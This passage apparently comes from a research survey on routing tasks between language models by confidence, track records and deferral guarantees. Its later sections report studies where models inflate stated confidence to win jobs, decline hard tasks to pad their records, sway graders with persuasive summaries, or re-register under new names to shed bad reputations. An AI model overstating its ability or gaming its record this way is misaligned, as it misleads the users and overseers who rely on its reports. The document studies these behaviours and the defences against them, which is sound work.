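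The gate saved so little because the model was confident about few problems, and those probably didn't take many tokens to solve anyway. It stated a confidence of 70% or more on between 74 and 126 of the 423 problems. If self-correction had used the usual 29,400 extra tokens on each of these, skipping it would have saved at least 5,000 tokens per problem averaged over the whole test, but the actual saving was 2,600.

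The prompt for the gate also included the difficulty level, so the gate doesn't test verbalized confidence alone. The model's estimates had an AUROC of 0.859 for separating problems it would solve from those it would fail. Difficulty level alone had an AUROC of 0.773 on the same problems, so the model's estimates added information.

### Combining the gate with the difficulty record

The supplement to the study describes a cascade that uses both signals. The model answers directly at 70% confidence or more, self-corrects between 10% and 70%, and follows the difficulty record below 10%. The cascade solved 75.2% of the problems with 41,700 tokens, so it looks like a version of the gate that uses fewer tokens but solves fewer problems.

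The difference comes almost entirely from how the two policies handled 94 problems for which the model gave no usable estimate, rather than from combining the signals. On 72 of these, the model began solving the problem and ran out of space before stating a number. The other 22 were service errors. The gate sent all 94 to self-correction, while the cascade apparently used fewer tokens on many of them. On the other 329 problems, both policies solved 75.4%, the gate with 46,400 tokens and the cascade with 46,700. Consulting the difficulty record when confidence was very low therefore made no visible difference, and it could hardly have made one, since at most 29 problems had confidence that low.

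Yang and colleagues also asked two other models to predict whether gpt-oss-120b would solve each problem directly. Llama-3.1-70B's predictions had an AUROC of 0.743 and Gemma-3-27B's had 0.768, compared with 0.756 for the difficulty level, which both models saw in the prompt. Their predictions therefore added little or nothing to the difficulty level, whereas gpt-oss-120b's own estimates clearly improved on it. This fits the idea that a model has some information about itself, but the evidence is weak without a test of how well gpt-oss-120b predicts the other models' success. gpt-oss-120b may also have solved some easy problems before stating its confidence.

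### Why predicting failure doesn't identify the right procedure

After answering directly, gpt-oss-120b predicted its failures even better, with an AUROC of 0.88 on 4,151 problems, much higher than coding agents achieved when reviewing their patches. But the deferral rule requires the chance of success under each alternative, and a single confidence number gives little information about those chances. The next table groups the test problems by the confidence the model stated before answering and shows the cheapest procedure that solved them.

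| Stated confidence | Problems | Direct answer | Self-correction | Planner, executor and reviewer | Group deliberation | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 29 | 14% | 28% | 24% | 10% | 24% |
| 20–40% | 104 | 22% | 40% | 13% | 12% | 14% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 49% | 30% | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| 60–80% | 52 | 75% | 15% | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| 80–100% | 74 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A direct answer is enough for 97% of the problems in the last row, where confidence is high. Any of the options could be the right one when confidence is low. A quarter of the problems in the first row were like the device bug in that they were not solved by any procedure, so extra work on them was wasted.

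Only 4.2% of all the problems needed group deliberation. When Yang and colleagues used low confidence to find them, about nine out of ten flagged problems didn't need deliberation, averaged over different cutoffs. Deliberating on those problems wastes many tokens. Self-correcting on every problem uses about 130,000 more tokens than answering directly for each additional problem solved. Switching from self-correction to deliberation on every problem uses about 5.5 million more tokens per additional solution, so a solution has to be worth about 40 times as much to justify the switch.

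One policy asked the model for its chance of success under each of the four procedures and weighed those estimates against each procedure's token use. It solved as many problems as the gate but used 52,900 tokens, more than always self-correcting.

gpt-oss-120b's confidence was also much less informative on two versions of a biology test, where its AUROC for predicting the model's failures fell to 0.58 and 0.61. On one version, the model answered 19% of questions correctly when it answered directly and 74% after group deliberation. A track record for the category would show this 55-point gain, which could justify deliberation on every question if right answers are valuable enough. The model's confidence on individual questions would add little to that decision.

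### Small models that pass questions to larger ones

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) directly measured whether low confidence identifies errors that a larger model can correct. The study tested three pairs of models on questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Both models in each pair came from the same family, and the small one had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the large one 3 to 4 billion. The study measured confidence as the gap between the token probabilities of the two leading answer options, so it doesn't show how well verbalized confidence would have worked.

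A small model's error is correctable if the large model answers the same question correctly. The AUROC in the table measures how well low confidence identifies questions with correctable errors, averaged over the three pairs. The gain is the increase in accuracy from sending the large model the half of the questions with the lowest confidence instead of a random half.

| Task | AUROC for correctable errors | Gain over random choice | Both models wrong |
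|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a text's topic | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 points | 11% to 12% |
| Reading comprehension | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 points | 21% to 28% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 points | 64% to 67% |

On the topic task, the small Qwen3 model alone reached 75.3% accuracy and the large one 84.3%. The pair achieved most of that gain, reaching 83.2%, by sending half of the questions to the large model.

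Confidence was nearly useless on the knowledge and reasoning questions. The large models could correct 15% to 18% of the small models' answers, but low confidence didn't help identify those answers. Even on the fifth of questions where they were most confident, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. All of these models are weak by late-2026 standards, and the large ones got at most 29% of the knowledge questions right. A stronger pair might leave fewer questions that neither model can answer.

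Using one confidence threshold for all four languages also gave them unequal access to the large model. For Qwen3 on reading comprehension, the share of questions passed to the large model differed by 30 percentage points between languages. English most often had the smallest share. When Hossen and colleagues passed on the same share in every language, English accuracy rose by 1.4 points on average and overall accuracy barely changed. Equal shares are fair in one sense, but the deferral rule would set each language's share by how much it gains from the large model.

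Running time fell by less than the share of questions the small model kept. When the small model passed half the questions to the large model, running time was between 1% and 32% lower than with the large model alone. The reduction was limited because the small model had to process every question first, and the questions it passed on were sometimes unusually long.

### Training a model to signal when it needs help

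Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, trained small models for routing with a method called Self-REF. A small model first answers the training questions. The researchers then add one special marker after its right answers and another after its wrong ones, and fine-tune the model to produce the correct marker without rewarding it for repeating its wrong answers. The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" marker divided by the total for both markers, so it is a token probability that the model learned from its own track record.

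The researchers measured how many questions an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to hand off before overall accuracy matched that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so a lower number is better.

| Confidence signal | MMLU | OpenbookQA (science) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Token probability after ordinary fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
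| Self-REF | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |

The comparison with verbalized confidence is unfair because the model that stated its confidence had not been fine-tuned to answer the questions. A more accurate small model can send fewer questions to the larger model even if its confidence estimates are no better. Ordinary fine-tuning is the closer comparison, and Self-REF still needed far fewer calls to the larger model than it did on MMLU and MedQA.

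On MMLU, the fine-tuned model's token probabilities were better calibrated than Self-REF, with a Brier score of 0.206 against 0.320, but routing with them meant handing off more than twice as many questions. The gains also depended on the training material. After training on OpenbookQA, the Llama model had to hand off about 70% of MMLU questions instead of about 40%. That removes half of the savings for this model, though Chuang and colleagues call the loss slight.

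### Deferral with a guarantee

A user who accepts a model's confident answers may want a limit on how many of them will be wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* describes a way to set a confidence threshold that provides such a limit. The method sends answers below the threshold to a person.

1. The model answers 200 questions with known answers and states its confidence in each.
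2. For each possible threshold, a program counts the answers at or above it and how many of those are wrong.
3. The program calculates an upper limit for the true error rate with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact probabilities of getting so few errors by luck.
4. It chooses the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the user's error budget. If no threshold qualifies, every question goes to a person.

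Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by luck. To correct for this, the program divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistaken guarantee by the number of thresholds, so with 20 thresholds, each limit has to hold with 99.75% confidence.

The error rate among accepted answers is then within the budget, with at least 95% confidence. This limit applies to the long-run rate, not to any particular answer. It assumes that future questions are independent draws from the same population as the 200 test questions, and that the model and prompt stay the same. The model's stated confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, because the program measures the error rate above each threshold directly.

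The study tested 11 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. With an error budget of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set received a threshold.

| Model and questions | Answers accepted | Errors among accepted answers | Errors among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
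| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

The models' error rates on the science questions were already well below 20%, so a guarantee based on the track record alone would probably have accepted almost the same answers. Verbalized confidence made a real difference only on TruthfulQA, where it selected a more reliable subset of the answers.

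No combination qualified at a maximum error rate of 10%, partly because 200 questions are too few to show that an error rate is that low. A model that makes 16 errors in 200 answers has an observed error rate of 8%, but the upper confidence limit on its true error rate is about 15% after correcting for testing 20 thresholds.

The assumption that future questions resemble the test questions also matters in practice. With thresholds set on the science questions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% error budget on TruthfulQA. Llama3.1-8B exceeded it by about 30 points, so about half of its accepted answers were wrong.

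### Guaranteeing a small loss of accuracy

An error budget ignores how well the next model or person would do. Wang and colleagues use a guarantee closer to the deferral rule. It limits the share of questions that stay with the local model and are answered wrongly when the stronger model would have answered correctly. This also limits the accuracy lost compared with sending every question to the stronger model. Setting the threshold requires both models to answer the same questions beforehand.

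They used this guarantee to test CalibSFT, their remedy for confidence that hardly varies. Before reinforcement learning, the model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The training set contains equal numbers of answers for each target value, so the model trains on low and medium confidence as well as high.

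In the routing test, Qwen3-8B answered 4,828 math questions and passed those with less confident answers to Qwen3.7-Flash, with a guaranteed loss of at most two percentage points. The table compares four reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and Rewarding Doubt (both described earlier), with and without CalibSFT as a first step.

| Training method | Questions passed on, without and with CalibSFT | Tokens of the stronger model saved | Overall accuracy |
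|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 46%, 39% | 23%, 36% | 83.3%, 82.5% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 43%, 36% | 27%, 42% | 83.2%, 82.6% |
| CoCA | 99%, 51% | 1%, 33% | 82.6%, 82.4% |
| DCPO | 83%, 33% | 6%, 44% | 82.6%, 82.8% |

Sending every question to the stronger model, Qwen3.7-Flash, gave an accuracy of 82.6%. CalibSFT reduced the number of questions passed on for all four methods. For RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, it also lowered accuracy by more than half a point, so part of the reduction came from accepting slightly worse results. Without CalibSFT, these two methods were more accurate than the stronger model alone. This is possible because the local model sometimes correctly answers a question that the stronger model would have got wrong.

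As in the Argonne study, the questions that the local model kept were easier than average. With CalibSFT, the RLCR model kept 61% of the questions but saved only 36% of the stronger model's tokens. These savings don't include the compute used to run Qwen3-8B on every question.

### Signals that appear during the work

A system can also wait until an agent gets stuck before switching models. In *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a fast model called Jev chooses actions in text-based games without writing out any reasoning. If Jev proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same observed situation, a slower reasoning model takes over for up to two actions. The method uses only the history of the current task, so it needs no confidence score or record of earlier tasks.

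In a game about finding objects with a map, Jev completed 39% of the tasks on its own. With help from one of seven reasoning models, it completed 99% on average and cost 31% less than using the reasoning model throughout. Repetition seems to be a useful signal of when to help. With the reasoning model GLM-5.3, help after a repetition led to 99% success, while about the same amount of help at random moments led to 74%. However, the random help came in single actions, so its timing may not explain the whole difference.

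Waiting for a loop before intervening is too late if one action can ruin the task. In a cooking game, GPT-6-Astra completed all 100 tasks when it made every decision, but only 83 when it helped Jev. All 17 failures followed an irreversible action by Jev, such as destroying a needed ingredient. Yu and colleagues conclude that preventing these failures requires a warning before the action. An advance estimate of success is meant to provide that warning.

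When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that the router choosing between a fast model and a reasoning model learned from when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. These signals are a track record and don't include a model's stated confidence. Only measured correctness shows directly whether a model succeeded. Switching models probably means the user was unhappy with the first answer, but users have no reason to switch if they don't notice a mistake.

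## When an agent gains by overstating its ability

A model that gives itself a 90% chance on bugs it fixes 60% of the time may just be overconfident. But if its developer earns a fee for every job the model wins, or if its training rewarded it for winning jobs, it may state 90% because a high number helps it get the work. The programmer can't tell these cases apart from the stated 90% alone. A correction fitted to past results keeps working for an honest error, which tends to stay the same size, but an agent that gains from high numbers can respond to the correction by stating higher ones.

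### Inflation by a model that knows its chances

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told gpt-oss-120b its true chance of success on each task, either 85% or 15%, to separate inflation from honest error. The model then chose which number to report to a user, and earned a fee only if the user delegated the task. It reported 85% on 98% of the easy (85%) tasks and 56% of the hard (15%) ones. If half of all tasks are easy, the model's true success rate on tasks where it reports 85% is about 60%.

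The prompt described the model as a "strategic" agent whose report need not match the truth, and told it to maximize its payoff. The experiment therefore shows that the model exaggerates when the prompt states the incentive, but not that deployed models do so without such a prompt.

The researchers also had the model judge its own chances on real mathematics questions. The game raised its overconfidence from 10 to 19 percentage points and halved the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers, from 29 points to 14. A user who knows that the model exaggerates can subtract the excess but can't restore the lost difference. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a trusting user would lose 68% of the benefit of delegating if the model behaved as it did in the two-number game. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model exaggerates could recover only 29% of that loss.

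### Why the highest claim wins

Suppose two agents offer to fix the programmer's bugs. A strong agent fixes 80% of them and says so, while a weak one fixes 50% and claims 95%.

| How the programmer chooses | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Highest claim | 50% |
| Coin toss | 65% |
| Accurate track records | 80% |

Adding honest agents doesn't help a programmer who always picks the agent that claims the highest ability. With nine strong agents and one weak one that overstates its ability, the programmer still gives every bug to the weak agent, while picking agents at random would fix 77% of the bugs.

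Honest errors do less harm. If ten agents each have a 70% chance of success and state it with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest of the ten claims will be about 85% on average. A programmer who picks the agent with the highest claim will expect too much of it, but it is no worse than the other nine.

*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) compared the same three ways of choosing, first with ten simulated agents and then with three versions of Anthropic's Claude.

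| Routing rule | Simulated agents, quality from 0 to 1 | Claude models, score from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| Highest claimed quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| Highest verified quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

The simulated result follows from Prakash's setup. Three of the ten agents claimed 0.35 to 0.45 more than their true quality, which put them above every honest agent, so they received all the work. The "verified" scores were the agents' true qualities, so 0.95 is what a perfect record would achieve. The simulation shows how much harm inflation of this size would do, but not how often real agents inflate their claims. Prakash also varied the share of inflating agents, the size of the inflation and the number of agents. Choosing agents by claimed scores did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 settings, mostly those where at least 30% of the agents inflated their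 claims by a medium or large amount.

The Claude models didn't choose their claims either. Prakash assigned the highest claim, 0.95, to a version of Claude Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences. The check used only ten tasks, and Claude Sonnet graded the answers and also wrote all of those in the verified condition. Verified scores only tied with random choice, so this check adds little to the simulation.

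In *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), the agents wrote their own bids. Each of ten models played every role in an office where a coordinator chose a legal, commercial or generalist reviewer for a contract. Only the legal reviewer could read the company policies needed to find the decisive flaw, but the coordinator chose another reviewer in 149 of 240 runs. The generalist, which had an incentive to win work, received 57% of the contracts and found the flaw in 35% of those, while the legal reviewer found it in 84% of the contracts it received.

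The generalist's self-ratings were about right on average, so exaggeration doesn't explain this well. Ma and colleagues compared these ratings with its success at finding three flaws, two of them more obvious than the decisive one. An accurate overall rating can therefore hide weakness at the most important part of the job. Removing the deadline pressure from the coordinator's instructions reduced wrong choices more than any other change the researchers tried, so promises of speed probably influenced its choices too.

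### Verified scores

A router can avoid inflated claims by ranking agents only on results that someone else has measured. Prakash proposes labeling every quality score with its source (the agent itself, the system's own log, a trusted third party or an outside benchmark) so that the router can ignore the agents' own claims. But Prakash doesn't supply the third party, and a verified score goes out of date when a developer changes the model.

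The score must also come from similar work. *Agora* (2026) auctions parts of a task to agents after adjusting their bids for verified competence. This adjustment can fail on unfamiliar sub-tasks. The system can then use the strongest agent overall or require a larger winning margin before switching to another agent.

### Penalties for false claims

A proper scoring rule, such as the squared error used in RLCR, makes honesty the best policy only if the agent gains nothing else from its report. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show why such a rule can fail when confidence also decides who gets the work. Overstating confidence by d adds d² to the expected squared error, so exaggerating enough to win a job pays whenever

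benefit of winning the job > weight of the penalty × d²

Suppose an agent believes its chance of success is 65% but must state 70% to win the job. With a penalty weight of $1, exaggerating costs it a quarter of a cent on average. If the job brings a profit of $1, the weight would have to exceed $400 to deter the agent, and it would have to be even higher if the agent believed its chance was closer to 70%.

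Zhou and colleagues tested this with six agents, built on Qwen and DeepSeek models, that competed for two places on each of 200 web-search queries. When the prompt rewarded selection, the agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 22 points compared with a neutral request, and 96% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Adding a squared-error penalty reduced the increase to 7 points, but 52% still crossed it.

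As a remedy, the researchers deducted the benefit of selection from the winner's payment and then paid every agent for accuracy. They gave the models a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. With this deduction, 2% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff, compared with 75% when the penalty was the only safeguard.

However, the platform has to know how much being selected is worth to each agent. In a simulation with a 5% error in that value, only about 15% of the system's selections matched those it would have made from honest reports. With a version that also charges agents for displacing others, 46.5% matched. Neither version accounts for benefits outside the platform, such as publicity.

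Checking every result can be expensive, so the platform can check a random sample and scale up the payments that depend on those checks. The incentive stays the same on average, but payments vary much more. When each result had a 10% chance of being checked, the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full checking.

Honest reports can still be poor forecasts. With the deduction in place, the agents stopped inflating their confidence and reported almost exactly what they had believed before the competition. But those beliefs were miscalibrated, and the Brier score was 0.41, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50% every time.

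A platform can also tie payment to the outcome and ignore the stated number. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) describes an auction that collects bids from model providers but settles payment only after checking the result. If an agent earns $4 for a fixed bug and pays $6 for a failure, it profits on average only when its chance of success is above 60%. The weak agent in the example would lose an average of $1 per bug, so it has no reason to win the job with a false claim. An agent that honestly overestimates itself would still take the job. The penalty also deters false claims only if the agent or its developer bears the loss.

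### Reputation updated from outcomes

A reputation system lets results gradually replace claims. In Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, agents rate their own skills when they register, and the system then updates each rating with a moving average of results. If each new result has a weight of 10%, the weak agent's rating after four jobs will on average be

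0.50 + 0.45 × 0.9⁴ = 0.795

This is just below the strong agent's 80%, so the weak agent gains about four jobs by making the false claim. Qi and colleagues tested their system only in a 50-round simulation.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates a job market and calculates an agent's reputation for each type of task with the shrinkage formula described earlier. It uses the average for all agents as the starting rate, gives older results less weight, and does not use stated confidence.

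Clients in this market weigh reputation against price. Under the standard settings, an agent with a reputation of 50% that charges half the budget is as attractive as one with a reputation of 79% that charges all of it. Among eight language models, gpt-oss-120b won the largest share of the work, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget. But the main experiments generated the quality of each job from a numerical skill level, and the models only decided when to bid, what to charge and when to train. The results describe bidding strategies and don't show whether clients can use reputation to find the best model for real work.

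In *DART*, Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026) measured the effect of reputation on task allocation in five simulated runs of 150 rounds, using 19 agents. Matching tasks to agents' skills gave a success rate of 89.1%, and adding reputation raised it to 90.4%. That gain is smaller than the typical variation between runs, which was about two points. The full system reached 93.3%, but it also balanced workloads, paid incentives and checked for abnormal behavior.

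### How an agent can manipulate its record

A weaker model can look better than a stronger one if it gets mostly easy tasks, and an agent can exploit this by declining hard work. Suppose the weak agent fixes 85% of small bugs and 15% of large ones, for 50% overall, while the strong agent fixes 80% of both kinds combined. If the weak agent declines every large bug, its record rises to 85%, above the strong agent's. Keeping a separate record for each difficulty level corrects this, but someone other than the agent has to judge the difficulty, since the agent could otherwise label its easy jobs as hard.

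DART's reputation score isn't adjusted for task difficulty, although its payments rise with task complexity. The simulation used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, which an open market wouldn't guarantee.

A log should also record the jobs an agent declined. Arghal and colleagues point out that a user sees a result only after delegating, so an agent can avoid a recorded failure by reporting low confidence and letting the user turn it down. But an honest agent should also report low confidence on a hopeless task. Counting refusals as failures would push agents to accept work they can't do, so the log should show refusals separately. From an entry such as "fixed 85% of the bugs it accepted, declined half", the programmer would know to check which bugs the agent declined.

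An agent can erase a bad record by starting again under a new name. In Qi and colleagues' system, an agent needs only a new cryptographic key to create a new identity, so the weak agent could re-register after every four jobs and claim 95% again. DART starts every agent at 0.50, which makes a new name attractive to any agent with a lower score. Its registry also records a deposit for each agent, which discourages new names if the agent loses it after bad work. Giving newcomers a very low score would also discourage new names, but honest new agents might then never get a first job. An entrance test graded by the platform would let them earn a starting score.

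An agent can raise its recorded success rate more by influencing the grader than by avoiding hard tasks. If persuasive summaries get 60% of the weak agent's failed patches accepted, its recorded success rate rises from 50% to 80%, the same as the strong agent's. Qi and colleagues let the person who issued a task rate the result, so a developer could register as both issuer and worker and give their own agent top marks. DART uses GPT-4o to score quality, alongside checks such as running test cases.

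Hidden tests and a grader with no stake in the result make it harder for an agent to gain by overstating its ability. Ma and colleagues gave credit for finding a contract flaw only if the supporting quotation matched the source text word for word. Without this rule, reviews would have received 54 more credits.

Even an honest grader can miss an unreliable agent that is rarely used. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) used claims from physics textbooks to test a registry that grades sources by their past errors. The registry graded three of the four sources correctly, but the one with the highest error rate appeared too rarely to receive a grade. An agent that keeps changing its name would never appear often enough under one name to be graded.
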